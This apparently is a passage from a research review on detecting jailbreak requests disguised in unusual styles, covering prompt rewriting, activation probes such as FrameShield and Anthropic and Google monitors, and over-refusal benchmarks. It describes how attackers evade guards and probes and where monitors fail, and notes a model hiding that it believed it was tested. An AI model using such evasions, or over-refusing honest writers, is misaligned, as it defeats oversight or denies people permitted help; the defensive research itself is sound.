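None of the five single-turn defences changed the average by more than three points, a difference that chance could explain. Most of the predicted signs of failure also appeared. Erase-and-Check had the same average whether it deleted up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt. The perplexity test flagged none of 3,000 records. The sequential monitor raised an alarm in 12% of the 2,526 conversations in which an attack succeeded, and in 15% of those in which no attack succeeded.

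The 13,800 records provide less evidence on individual defences than their number suggests. Four of the six models refused all 100 single-turn prompts without any defence, so only Phi-4 and Granite had much room to improve. The judge was LLaMA Guard 3 8B, and paraphrasing an answer can change its verdict, although people checked a sample of its labels.

Pratap and colleagues stress that defences can backfire, and their main example is the rise on Phi-4 from 24% to 38% with SmoothLLM. They suggest that typing errors can make a weakly trained model stop refusing. But some of the other increases can't be effects of the defence. Erase-and-Check can only block a prompt or let it through, so it can't make a model answer more prompts, yet DeepSeek's rate rose from zero to 11% with it. Something else must have differed between those runs, and it may have contributed to the rise on Phi-4 too.

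They also argue that a rewrite that preserves meaning cannot stop an attack that lies in the meaning. This is too strong as an objection to rewriting in general. Models usually refuse a harmful request when its goal is stated plainly, so a useful rewrite has to keep the goal and remove the framing that disguises it. A faithful paraphrase, as used in semantic smoothing, keeps both. Style neutralisation and back-translation try to recover only the goal, but the audit tested neither.

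### What rewriting costs

Every method here needs extra computation. Wang and colleagues timed Vicuna 13B on ordinary prompts. Each prompt took 42 seconds without a defence, 45 with paraphrasing, 87 with back-translation and 128 with SmoothLLM. Stopping the second answer after 20 tokens, enough to see whether it was a refusal, cut back-translation to 50 seconds.

Rewriting also loses details that honest users care about. In one of Ji and colleagues' examples, a user asks for a film review in English and in lower case, and the summary omits the request for English. When GPT-3.5 answered paraphrased versions of ordinary prompts in their tests, the share of explicit instructions it followed fell from 61% to 50%. With summaries it fell to 43%. Summarising was therefore among the most damaging rewrites, although it was also the single rewrite that worked best against PAIR on Vicuna. The trained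 selector limited the loss to two percentage points by mostly choosing light edits for harmless prompts.

Style neutralisation would do more damage when the request depends on the style of the input. A model that is given only a prose version of a poem can't help the user with its metre, and a neutral version of the panicked plea might leave out the one-hour deadline.

Jain and colleagues suggest paraphrasing only the prompts that a detector has flagged. Bayoumi and colleagues tried a similar design and abandoned it. Their classifier passed 116 of the 300 harmful requests as safe, and those 116 accounted for 73% of the successful attacks.

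Another option is to use the neutral version only as a test, as back-translation does with its guess. If the model refuses the neutral version, the user gets a refusal, and if not, the model answers the original prompt. Honest users' prompts would then keep their style and details. But the rewriter's mistakes become more dangerous. If the rewriter misses the harmful goal, the original attack gets through, whereas replacing the prompt with the neutral version would have hidden that goal from the answering model too.

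An attacker can also target the rewriter, because it is itself a language model that reads the attacker's text. Jain and colleagues used an automated search to find a string that made a Llama 2 paraphraser reproduce all ten tokens of an attack. The search needed the paraphraser's weights, which an ordinary chat user doesn't have. Even without an attacker, ChatGPT occasionally answered a harmless prompt instead of paraphrasing it, and Vicuna, which received that answer as its prompt, thanked the user for the information.

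Checking the answer may add more protection than further changes to the prompt. In Bayoumi and colleagues' test on Qwen, marking the user's message as data rather than instructions cut the attack success rate from 34.0% to 20.3%, and adding a safety reminder cut it only to 18.3%. The rate fell to 9.7% when Qwen also reread each answer in a fresh context, without the attacker's prompt, and could block it.

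## Can a monitor of the model's internal state detect a disguised request?

A monitor that reads a model's activations can detect many disguised requests, and it needs so little computation that a company can run it on every conversation. But its accuracy depends heavily on the prompts it was trained on. Some monitors that were almost perfect on familiar prompts missed nearly every harmful prompt in a new collection. In the systems that Anthropic and Google describe, the monitor passes doubtful cases to a language model for checking. There is very little direct evidence on how well these monitors detect requests disguised as verse.

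### Why look at activations?

To give useful advice in reply to the poem about the wine stain, a model has to infer that the writer wants to get wine out of wool, so its activations must carry that information in some form by the time it writes the advice. A lexical filter can't use this information, but a monitor that reads activations might. The attacker also has less control over activations than over words.

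A model may identify what a request asks for without representing it as harmful. Chua and colleagues found that rewriting a request suppressed the model's internal signal of harm at the end of the prompt, but that the signal returned while the model wrote its answer. A monitor that continues to read the model's internal state during the answer may therefore catch a disguised request that it missed in the prompt.

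The simplest monitor is a linear probe that runs at every token and converts its score $z_t$ at position $t$ into a probability of harm:

$$p_t = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z_t}}$$

A score of 2 becomes a probability of about 0.88, and a score of −3 becomes about 0.05. When the probability passes a threshold, the system can stop the answer or ask a guard model to check it.

A probe adds little computation because it uses activations the model has already computed. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate guard model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token.

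### Compliance as a weighing of reasons

Farzam and colleagues designed a monitor specifically for requests that keep a harmful goal and change the framing. They start from a formal model in which a prompt combines a goal $G$ with a framing $F$. The goal determines a task $T$, which has rewards $r_T$ and penalties $b_T$ on several considerations, such as helpfulness and safety. The framing determines how much weight, $\omega(F)$, each consideration gets:

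$$\Pi = \omega(F) \cdot (r_T - b_T)$$

The language model complies if $\Pi$ is above a threshold $U$.

Suppose a harmful task scores +3 for helpfulness and −5 for safety, and the threshold is 0. With a weight of 1 on each, the weighted sum is $\Pi = 3 - 5 = -2$ and the model refuses. If a fictional framing cuts the weight on safety to 0.4, $\Pi = 3 - 2 = 1$ and the model complies with the same task.

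The formal model is a clear statement of the idea, but the experiments don't test it because they don't measure its rewards, penalties, weights or threshold. It also assumes that framing changes only how much the penalty counts. A metaphor might instead keep the language model from detecting the harm, so that there is no penalty to weigh. Either process would lead to the same answer, and the experiments on verse haven't settled which one happens.

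### Pairs that share a goal or a framing

To separate goal from framing, the researchers needed pairs of prompts with the same goal but different framings, and pairs with the same framing but different goals. For the stained jumper, a film scene in which a dry cleaner removes the wine and a lesson plan on removing it would share a goal. The film scene would share a framing with one in which the dry cleaner removes ink from a silk shirt.

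Farzam and colleagues built the dataset GoalFrameBench from jailbreak prompts produced by the automated attack PAIR and harmless prompts from standard benchmarks. They used GPT-4.1 to write up to ten variations of each goal and each framing while keeping the other constant. The originals and variations came to 5,286 prompts, and adding 983 plain requests with no special framing brought the total to 6,269. The dataset contains 86,824 pairs of prompts with the same goal and 89,419 with the same framing.

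The published examples suggest that some rewrites changed the goal. One goal was to write a post explaining how to bribe a university official, but the rewritten prompt asks for a letter requesting advice. Another prompt, labelled harmless, asks for a chapter of a novel that includes step-by-step techniques for recruiting people into a cult. Prompts were labelled by their intended goal, so errors like these put some of them in the wrong class.

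### How ReDAct splits an activation in two

ReDAct is a small neural network that turns an activation vector $\Phi$ from one layer into two shorter vectors, $v_g$ for the goal and $v_f$ for the framing. The language model's own weights stay fixed. Training minimises the sum of three terms:

$$L = L_{\text{contrastive}} + 0.5\,L_{\text{orth}} + L_{\text{recon}}$$

The contrastive term rewards similar vectors for prompts that share a factor. For the goal vector of prompt $i$, it is

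$$-\log \frac{e^{v_i \cdot v_{i+}/\tau}}{e^{v_i \cdot v_{i+}/\tau} + \sum_j e^{v_i \cdot v_j/\tau}}$$

where $i+$ is a prompt with the same goal in a different framing, and $j$ runs over prompts with other goals. The constant $\tau$, set at 0.1, makes small differences in similarity count for more. If the similarity is 0.9 for the matching prompt and 0.7 for a single non-matching one, the fraction is about 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If both similarities are 0.9, the fraction is 0.5 and the loss rises to 0.69. The framing vector has a term of the same form.

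The orthogonality term is the average of $(v_g \cdot v_f)^2$, which is zero when the two vectors are at right angles. It penalises overlap between the vectors to keep them from becoming copies of each other. Some overlap is natural because not every goal makes sense in every framing, so Farzam and colleagues don't try to reduce the term to zero.

For the reconstruction term, a decoder $\hat h$ tries to rebuild the original activation from the two vectors:

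$$L_{\text{recon}} = \lVert \hat h(v_g, v_f) - \Phi \rVert^2$$

This stops ReDAct from throwing away information that the other two terms don't need.

Vectors at right angles can still contain the same information. If $v_g = (a, b)$ and $v_f = (-b, a)$, their dot product is always zero, but each can be computed from the other. The researchers also tried adding a training penalty to reduce this leakage. They proved that under ideal training each vector would fully identify its own factor, but not that it would exclude information about the other factor.

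### How separate are the two vectors?

The researchers measured the separation with $\eta^2$, the share of a vector's variation that a set of categories explains. These are the results for Llama 3 8B.

| Vector | Explained by goal | Explained by framing |
|---|---|---|
| Goal vector | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| Framing vector | 0.18 | 0.22 |

The framing vector therefore tracks framing only slightly better than the goal. Results are similar for the other models except Mistral 7B, for which the paper gives two sets of figures. In one set, the vector tracks framing better (0.23 against 0.19), and in the other it tracks the goal slightly better (0.26 against 0.25).

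Some of this apparent tracking may be chance. If $n$ prompts fall at random into $k$ categories, the expected value of $\eta^2$ is not zero but

$$\frac{k-1}{n-1}$$

If each of the 983 plain requests has its own goal and the measurement covers all 6,269 prompts, chance alone would give a value of about 0.16. Chance could therefore account for most of the 0.18 in the framing vector's goal column. Correcting for chance would also lower the 0.22 for framing, but the size of that correction depends on the number of different framings, which the paper doesn't give. The raw figures show at best a partial separation between goal and framing.

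### FrameShield

FrameShield uses the framing vector to look for prompts whose framing differs from that of harmless ones. It first collects framing vectors from about 1,200 harmless prompts and calculates their mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma = U \Lambda U^\top$. It then whitens the vector of each new prompt:

$$z = \Lambda^{-1/2}\, U^\top (v_f - \mu)$$

Whitening rotates and rescales the vector so that harmless prompts vary by the same amount in every direction. A small departure in a direction where harmless prompts hardly vary then counts as much as a large one in a direction where they vary widely.

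Next, FrameShield removes the $r$ main directions, which account for 80% of the original variation among harmless prompts. It adds up the squares of what remains:

$$s = \sum_{i > r} z_i^2$$

Suppose the whitened vector is $(2, 1, 3)$ and the first two directions are the main ones. Only the 3 remains, so the score is $3^2 = 9$. If harmless framing vectors follow a normal distribution, 95% of harmless prompts should score below 3.84, the cut-off for one remaining direction (one degree of freedom). FrameShield flags the prompt because its score is above this cut-off.

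A vector of $(4, 3, 1)$ would score 1 and pass, although it is further from the harmless average overall. The method treats any amount of variation along the main directions as normal.

FrameShield has two versions. FrameShield-Last reads the model's final layer. FrameShield-Crit tests the layers in the second half of the model on 125 harmless and 125 harmful prompts, and uses the layer that best separates the two groups.

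### FrameShield against JBShield

Farzam and colleagues compared FrameShield with JBShield, a 2025 method that checks the activations for directions associated with harmful content and with jailbreaks. This table shows the percentage of GoalFrameBench prompts that each method classified correctly.

| Model | JBShield (%) | FrameShield-Last (%) | FrameShield-Crit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 75 | 82 | 76 |
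| Llama 2 7B | 73 | 58 | 80 |
| Vicuna 7B | 60 | 67 | 81 |
| Vicuna 13B | 63 | 76 | 81 |
| Mistral 7B | 71 | 79 | 76 |
| Qwen2 0.5B | 59 | 66 | 74 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 66 | 79 | 94 |
| Qwen3 4B | 70 | 76 | 89 |

FrameShield-Crit was more accurate than JBShield on all eight models, though by only one point on Llama 3. FrameShield-Last was more accurate than JBShield on seven of the models but much less accurate on Llama 2.

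Accuracy hides which kind of error a method makes. The paper also gives the F1 score, which combines the share of jailbreaks caught with the share of flags that were right. With accuracy $A$, the jailbreaks that a method correctly flagged make up this share of all the prompts:

$$\frac{F_1 (1 - A)}{2(1 - F_1)}$$

For FrameShield-Last on Llama 2, accuracy $A$ is 0.58 and $F_1$ is 0.70, which implies that correctly flagged jailbreaks made up 49% of all test prompts. If half the test prompts were jailbreaks, it caught about 98% of them but also flagged about 82% of the harmless prompts, when its threshold should have flagged only 5% of those. On Vicuna 7B and Qwen2 0.5B, the same calculation gives false alarms on about 65% of harmless prompts. Either the harmless vectors don't follow a normal distribution, or the harmless test prompts differed from the reference prompts.

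On Llama 3, the same reasoning implies that JBShield caught about 75% of jailbreaks and flagged 25% of harmless prompts, while FrameShield-Crit caught about 53% and flagged only about 1%. Their accuracies differ by one percentage point, but a developer might strongly prefer one to the other.

In a second test, on the original PAIR prompts, FrameShield-Last had higher accuracy than JBShield on six of the eight models. That comparison is unreliable because the two methods were apparently tested on different mixes of prompts. On Mistral 7B, FrameShield's 92% accuracy and F1 of 0.64 are possible only if jailbreaks made up less than about a sixth of the prompts, while JBShield's 88% accuracy and F1 of 0.88 are possible only if they made up at least two fifths.

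### Does FrameShield detect harm?

FrameShield checks for unusual framing, not for a harmful goal. In one published set of examples, GPT-4.1 used the same film-script framing for two requests, one about cheating in exams and one about protecting creative work from piracy. A detector that used only the framing could not tell them apart. To classify both correctly, FrameShield would have to use information about the goal that remains in the framing vector, or small differences in how GPT-4.1 worded the two prompts.

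A test on new categories of goal also suggests that FrameShield's accuracy depends partly on the goal. The researchers built the harmless reference from some categories and tested FrameShield on others, which should have made little difference if it relied only on framing. FrameShield-Crit's accuracy rose on three models but fell on five, including drops from 94% to 65% on Qwen2.5 7B and from 81% to 59% on Vicuna 13B.

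A more important test for stylistic attacks would hold back a type of framing, because attackers can choose any framing. The paper doesn't report such a test, and it doesn't test verse. Its printed framings are scenarios, such as a film script, a novel, advice to a friend or a security assessment. If the harmless reference contained no poems, FrameShield might well flag a harmful poem as unusual, but it might also flag the harmless poem about the wine stain for the same reason. It would be better to flag requests that combine an unusual framing with a sign of a harmful goal. ReDAct already produces a goal vector, but FrameShield doesn't use it.

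Farzam and colleagues also trained ReDAct on different layers and found that the goal and framing signals were strongest at different depths. Training converged faster on later layers, which may mean the two signals are easier to separate there. They suggest that models process goal and framing through distinct pathways. The result is consistent with that, but it shows only where a trained network can read each signal most easily. Showing that the pathways are separate would require changing one signal and checking that the other stayed the same.

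### Probes that learn the wrong pattern

Probes trained to recognise harm directly have a different problem. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) trained simple classifiers on the final activations of seven models with between 4 and 72 billion parameters. Each classifier learned to separate one set of harmful prompts from one set of ordinary instructions, and was at least 98% accurate on new prompts from those sets.

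The classifiers missed most of the harmful prompts in two other standard sets, HarmBench and AdvBench. The best one detected 31% of the requests in HarmBench and 43% of those in AdvBench. A classifier for Gemma 3 27B, trained on the ForbiddenQuestions dataset, detected none of the HarmBench requests and 1% of those in AdvBench.

Random guessing would do better than that, so this classifier had probably learned a misleading rule. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while the ordinary instructions in the training set are usually commands, as are most HarmBench and AdvBench requests. A classifier could separate the training sets by treating questions as harmful and commands as harmless. Tasawong and colleagues found a similar pattern in a guard model's training data, but with the labels reversed.

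Wang and colleagues looked for such rules in three ways. First, they tested a simple statistical classifier that counted words and short phrases. It was 84–100% accurate on the familiar prompts, so high accuracy on those prompts doesn't require understanding what they mean.

Next, they had GPT-4o rewrite harmful prompts as harmless ones with the same grammar, for example by changing a question about making a bomb into one about making bread. They then had it paraphrase those harmless prompts to remove the original sentence pattern. The table shows how often the classifiers correctly labelled prompts based on AdvBench, which was part of their training data this time.

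| Model | Original, harmful (%) | Same grammar, harmless (%) | Paraphrased, harmless (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 99.0 | 24.4 | 82.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.5 | 20.6 | 96.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 99.5 | 26.4 | 99.8 |

The classifiers flagged about three quarters or more of the harmless prompts with the original grammar, and far fewer after paraphrasing. This is strong evidence that they relied on sentence patterns. The researchers paraphrased only harmless prompts, so the test doesn't directly show how many harmful prompts would escape detection if paraphrased, but an attacker would have good reason to try paraphrasing them.

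Finally, they tested harmless questions that contain alarming words, and the classifiers flagged 40–80% of them.

### Is the failure in the probe or the model?

When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether prompts were harmful, the models labelled at least 96% correctly, including the HarmBench and AdvBench requests. So the models can detect the harm in these prompts, even though the classifiers on their activations could not. However, the researchers did not try direct questioning on their reworded prompts, so it is only known to work this well on standard benchmarks.

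They conclude that probes inherently learn superficial patterns, since changing the layer or the type of classifier did not help. This conclusion is too strong, because each classifier learned from at most about 500 prompts from each of two collections that differ in many ways besides harm, and almost any classifier would find an easy difference. Karne's guard model had a similar fault, and adding harmless requests with the same kinds of wording removed most of its false alarms. The same remedy might improve probes.

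The finding is still a serious warning that a probe's accuracy on prompts like those in its training data is almost no guide to its accuracy on prompts in a new style. FrameShield's results on familiar framings may not carry over to new ones either.

### Anthropic's monitor

Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic built their system in response to attacks on the company's previous guards, which checked the prompt and the answer separately. Attackers got past those guards by asking the model to reply in code words, metaphors or riddles, which a guard that checked only the answer classified as harmless. Because attackers can disguise the answer as well as the request, checking answers alone is less reliable than it seems. The new guards check each answer together with the prompt.

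The team also added a linear probe that reads every layer of the model as it answers. They made two changes to the probe's training so that it could work one token at a time. The first averages the probe's scores over 16 consecutive tokens. If one token scores 8 and the other fifteen score −2, the average is about −1.4, so a single high-scoring token doesn't trigger the monitor.

The second deals with conversations that start innocently and become harmful. Each training conversation has only one label, so ordinary training would push the probe to suspect the innocent opening too. The team instead weighted the error at each position $t$ according to its averaged score $\bar z_t$:

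$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}}}$$

If the opening scores −3 and a later passage scores 2, the later passage gets over 99% of the weight, so the probe can treat the opening as harmless with almost no penalty. In a harmless conversation, the same formula puts most of the weight on any false alarm.

The attack success rate with the probe was about 1.4% across about 7,000 attempts by people to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The probe almost matched a guard fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Combining the probe with the guard worked better than using either alone, and better than combining two guards. The probe's scores also agreed less with a guard's scores than the two guards' scores agreed with each other, so the model's activations probably add information that the guards don't extract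 from the text.

In the final system, the probe reads every conversation and sends suspicious ones to a guard. The decision then depends on both scores:

$$z = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{guard}}$$

In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the guard, and the system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. The system needed 3.5% as much computation as the previous guards.

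The evidence that the new system is safer than the previous guards is weaker than the evidence that it needs much less computation. In about 198,000 attempts over 1,736 hours, attackers found one serious weakness, a rate of 0.005 per thousand attempts, compared with 0.019 for the previous guards. But a single discovery is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.028, even if the attempts were independent.

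The attackers could write in any style, which makes this a more realistic test than a fixed set of prompts. But the published results cover only these weapons and don't report each style separately, so they can't show whether a request written as a poem is harder to detect than a plain one.

### Google's probes

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes designed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. This work informed the monitors that Google DeepMind now uses in Gemini. These requests are hard to identify because attackers and defenders often ask for the same things.

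The probes they describe read only the prompt, and those trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. A common design averages the scores of all the tokens. If ten tokens in a 1,000-token prompt score 5 and the rest score −1, the average is −0.94 and the harmful passage disappears. The researchers' alternative, MultiMax, takes the highest score instead:

$$f = \sum_h \max_j \; v_h \cdot y_j$$

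Here $y_j$ is a processed version of the activation at token $j$, and each $v_h$ is a learned vector that detects a different feature. In the example, a MultiMax probe with one such vector would return 5. Taking a maximum makes the probe sensitive to stray high scores. Another version reduces this sensitivity by first averaging over ten neighbouring tokens.

The probes needed both a better design and training on varied kinds of prompt. This supports the view that the failures Wang and colleagues found came partly from narrow data. Kramár and colleagues report that, even with both changes, jailbreaks and long conversations remained a problem, and that their methods did not much reduce the success of adaptive attackers.

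As at Anthropic, combining a probe with a language model gave the best results. The system uses the probe's classification when its score is very low or very high, and otherwise sends the prompt to the language model. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than using the probe or Flash alone, though the error bars were wide.

The language model helps only when the probe's score is uncertain. If the probe gives a poem a confidently low score, the poem never reaches the language model, however well that model would have interpreted the metaphors. A developer who worries about stylistic attacks should therefore measure how many harmful poems reach the language model.

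Training labels are another possible weak point. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes a more recent probe trained on labels from an LLM judge. If the judge misses harm in certain styles, as some judges did with stories, the probe may learn to miss it too. The paper also leaves open whether the probe works on other deployed systems.

### Turning activations into text

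A probe answers only the question its designers trained it on. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a tool that instead produces a written description of an activation. One language model, $V$, turns the activation $h$ into text, and another, $R$, tries to rebuild the activation from that text. Training makes the rebuilt activation as close as possible to the original:

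$$\lVert R(V(h)) - h \rVert^2$$

For the wine poem, a good description might mention cleaning wool, although the poem does not. A person or a guard model could then judge the plain description, much as style neutralisation lets a model judge a plain version of the prompt. But the description would come from what the model had worked out, so a separate model would not need to interpret the poem.

Using the tool to detect disguised requests is still speculative. The researchers mainly used it to audit the model's own behaviour, for example to find cases where Claude believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Training also doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true, only for helping to rebuild the activation. The descriptions became more informative during training, but a plausible one can still be wrong.

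Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team considers improving monitors that read activations more urgent because newer models may do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which would make it harder to find problems by reading their output. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. The team is mainly concerned about misbehaviour by the model itself, not disguised requests from users.

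## Do the defences hold up against honest unusual writing and adaptive attackers?

Attackers who could adapt to a defence beat most of the published defences that researchers tested. A defence that reacts to style may also block honest people who write in unusual ways. Checking prompts in stages can greatly reduce false alarms, but there is hardly any evidence on which writers the remaining false alarms affect. Developers publish some figures on over-refusal and jailbreaks, but seldom say how much either depends on a prompt's wording.

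### Why most flags are false alarms

Attacks are rare, so a detector that sounds accurate can be wrong almost every time it flags a prompt. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 harmless prompts and 100 attacks, and its detector flags 5% of the harmless prompts and 80% of the attacks. That makes 50,000 false alarms and 80 correct flags. The share of flags that are correct is

$$\frac{80}{80 + 50{,}000} \approx 0.16\%$$

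or about one in 600. Detecting every attack would add only 20 correct flags. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.05% would help far more, because about one flag in seven would then be correct.

A 5% false alarm rate is too high if the service refuses every flagged prompt, but it may be acceptable if flagged prompts only go to a stronger check. Suppose the stronger check flags 1% of the harmless prompts it receives and 90% of the attacks. It runs on about 50,000 prompts instead of a million and flags 500 harmless prompts and 72 attacks, so about one in eight of its flags is correct.

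The second stage also wrongly clears eight attacks that the first had flagged. A developer can compensate by making the first stage flag more prompts. If it flagged 10% of harmless prompts and 95% of attacks, the two stages together would detect about 86 attacks, with 1,000 false alarms.

These figures hold only if the second check is as accurate on flagged prompts as on any others. If both checks tend to flag verse, the second will probably flag a harmless poem that the first has flagged. If the second check wrongly flagged 20% of the harmless prompts that reached it, 10,000 of the original 50,000 false alarms would remain. It therefore helps to combine checks that tend to make different mistakes, such as Anthropic's probe and guard model.

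Checking traffic in two stages mainly saves computation. Cunningham and colleagues report that a single guard reading every exchange refused 0.038% of real traffic, while their final two-stage system refused 0.050% with about a fortieth of the computation. Both rates include correct refusals, so the false alarm rates can't be higher. The first version of the system refused 0.38%.

### Measuring over-refusal

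*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) defines over-refusal as declining to help when a safe and plausible answer is possible. One of its examples is a shopkeeper who asks which shoplifting methods to watch for.

The earlier XSTest had 250 handwritten harmless prompts. Cui and colleagues built a larger test by having a lightly restricted language model write harmful requests and turn each into five harmless ones that still looked alarming. Three other models then voted on whether the rewritten prompts were safe. The benchmark has 80,000 harmless prompts, including a hard subset of about 1,000 that several leading models had refused. It also has 600 harmful prompts, so that a model can't score well by answering everything.

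In a study of 32 models, the rank correlation between refusing harmful prompts and refusing hard harmless ones was 0.89. Most models of that period were safer largely because they refused more prompts of both kinds. This pattern was not necessarily permanent, since newer models already tended to refuse fewer harmless prompts than their predecessors.

*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) provides more recent figures. In August 2026, Jordan gave each prompt once to each of six models and counted a reply as a refusal only if two LLM judges agreed that it was one. FalseReject is a newer set of harmless prompts that look harmful.

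| Model | XSTest (%) | OR-Bench hard subset (%) | FalseReject (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4 | 6.2 | 15.7 |
| Claude Opus 5, including prompts blocked by a classifier | 1.6 | 23.6 | 28.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6 | 32.8 | 45.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8 | 9.9 | 26.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8 | 25.9 | 36.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4 | 19.3 | 27.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4 | 7.0 | 15.2 |

XSTest has become too easy to separate these models, but the other two sets still separate them. In the second row, Anthropic's separate classifier stopped 17.4% of the hard OR-Bench prompts, nearly three times as many as Opus 5 itself refused. A test of the model alone would therefore miss most of the refusals that users would meet.

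These rates are much higher than an ordinary user would see, because the prompts were chosen to provoke refusals. Some of the refusals may be correct. Cui and colleagues' checks imply that under 2% of their prompts are really harmful, but models are more likely to refuse harmful prompts, so these could make up a larger share of the hard subset.

Measured refusal rates also depend on how refusals are counted. Cui and colleagues searched answers to the full set for stock refusal phrases, and the results were within 2.4 percentage points of GPT-4's labels on the two older models they checked. On Jordan's prompts, the same kind of search gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, compared with the judges' 20.9%, because the model often began with a refusal phrase and then answered. It gave Opus 5 a rate of 7.0%, compared with the judges' 11.5%, because that model refuses in a more conversational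 way. Studies also differ in how they count partial answers. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) counts a safe partial answer to a FalseReject prompt as a success, whereas Jordan's judges labelled partial answers separately.

Cui and colleagues told the model that rewrote harmful requests for OR-Bench not to use a fictional or theoretical style, because it kept turning the requests into questions about films. This made the prompts more varied, but a good result on OR-Bench is weak evidence of how a model treats harmless stories.

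### Who gets the false alarms?

A low average can hide a high rate for a small group. Suppose 2% of harmless prompts are in an unusual style, and a detector flags 20% of those but only 0.5% of the rest. The overall false alarm rate is

$$0.02 \times 20\% + 0.98 \times 0.5\% = 0.89\%$$

The unusual writers send one prompt in 50 but receive 45% of the false alarms.

Poets are at obvious risk of being wrongly refused, since a filter trained on harmful verse may learn to flag harmless verse too. Second-language writers may use roundabout wording because they don't know the usual term, and people in distress may write the kind of urgent plea that attackers imitate. After a refusal, a poet can usually restate the question in prose, but a second-language writer may not have another way to put it, and someone in distress may give up.

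Little is known about whether this happens in practice. There seem to be no published measurements of over-refusal by dialect for current models, and very few by register. The closest study, *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026), covers English, French and German and finds that small models refuse more when the prompt gives a criminal-law context. Claims of legal authority raised refusals further, and the paper cites a similar result for explicit authorisation in cybersecurity. Cisco's Talos group saw the opposite in hackers' logs, where claiming permission usually worked. A legal context changes the subject as well as the register, so the paper doesn't isolate the effect of style.

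The evidence about technical writing is better. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) tested the first version of Anthropic's guards on harmless chemistry questions. The guards flagged 1.5% of the questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, but 26% of the graduate-level questions from GPQA. A false alarm rate measured on general traffic would not have revealed this. Larger guards generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness, so the problem may shrink as guards get better at chemistry, but that would not help a guard that has learned to flag unusual grammar.

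Explaining a good purpose may not help honest users either. Jordan compared 88 pairs of requests that differed only in who would benefit. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 75% of the requests that would help others and 77% of the self-serving ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Asking for an explanation of the same topic instead of usable material, such as instructions or code, did help. When Jordan rewrote 265 refused requests this way, 263 were no longer refused. This approach can often help users who only want to understand a topic, but not those with a legitimate need for the instructions.

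### Why fixed attacks flatter a defence

Researchers often test a defence on a fixed collection of known jailbreaks. Suppose a developer trains a guard on harmful requests written as poems, letters and news reports, then tests it on new requests in the same forms. The guard might block them all. But an attacker who found that poems no longer worked would try a sermon or a recipe, and the test doesn't show how the guard would respond to those forms.

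A fixed test is therefore better at showing that a defence is weak than that it is strong. The attackers in Pratap and colleagues' audit didn't know which defence they faced and used prompts already in circulation, yet the five single-prompt defences made almost no difference on average. An attacker who knew about those defences should do at least as well. If the defences had blocked everything, the result would have been much harder to interpret. OpenAI acknowledged this problem in its December 2025 system card for GPT-5.2, writing that its near-perfect results on prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that a model reads) "overrepresent robustness" because it could test only the attacks it knew about.

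Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against adaptive attackers. The attackers succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

This is a strong reason to distrust results from fixed tests, but it applies only indirectly to stylistic attacks, because most of the 12 defences were designed against prompt injection, not disguised requests from users. None is known to be a probe that reads activations, but adaptive attacks remained a problem for Kramár and colleagues' probes.

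Nasr and colleagues also gave their attackers ample computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take. Effort does matter to a company that mainly wants to deter attackers. In tests by Cunningham and colleagues, attackers found four jailbreaks that worked on every target question against the earlier guards, taking 27 hours on average for each. Against a guard that read the prompt and the answer together, they found only one such jailbreak, which took 100 hours. The time needed to find a jailbreak is a useful measure, but five cases are too few for a firm comparison.

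The results also depend on who the attackers are. Participants in Anthropic's bounty programme found no such jailbreak for an intermediate version of the system, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and considerable effort.

Nasr and colleagues still think detectors are worth using, because they stop some unsophisticated attackers. Judging by the Talos logs, there are many such attackers.

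### What a sound test would need

A fair test of a defence against stylistic attacks has to rule out several other explanations for a good result.

| The test should include | Otherwise |
|---|---|
| Styles that were absent from training | The defence may recognise only the styles it has seen |
| Harmless text in the same styles | A defence that blocks every poem looks perfect |
| People who check that each rewrite keeps the request | A rewrite that lost its harmful goal counts as a blocked attack |
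| The same stated number of attempts for plain and restyled requests | Extra attempts look like an effect of style |
| A check of the judge's errors in each style | A judge that misses harm in stories makes the defence look better |
| An attacker who knows the defence and can adjust to it | The result covers only old attacks |

The harmless text has to be plentiful. If a defence flags none of $n$ harmless poems, the highest false alarm rate $p$ that is still reasonably compatible with that result satisfies

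$$(1 - p)^n = 0.05$$

which gives roughly $p = 3/n$. After 300 poems without a false alarm, the true rate could still be 1%. Showing that it is no higher than 0.05%, the share of all traffic that Anthropic's system refused, would take about 6,000 harmless poems without a single false alarm.

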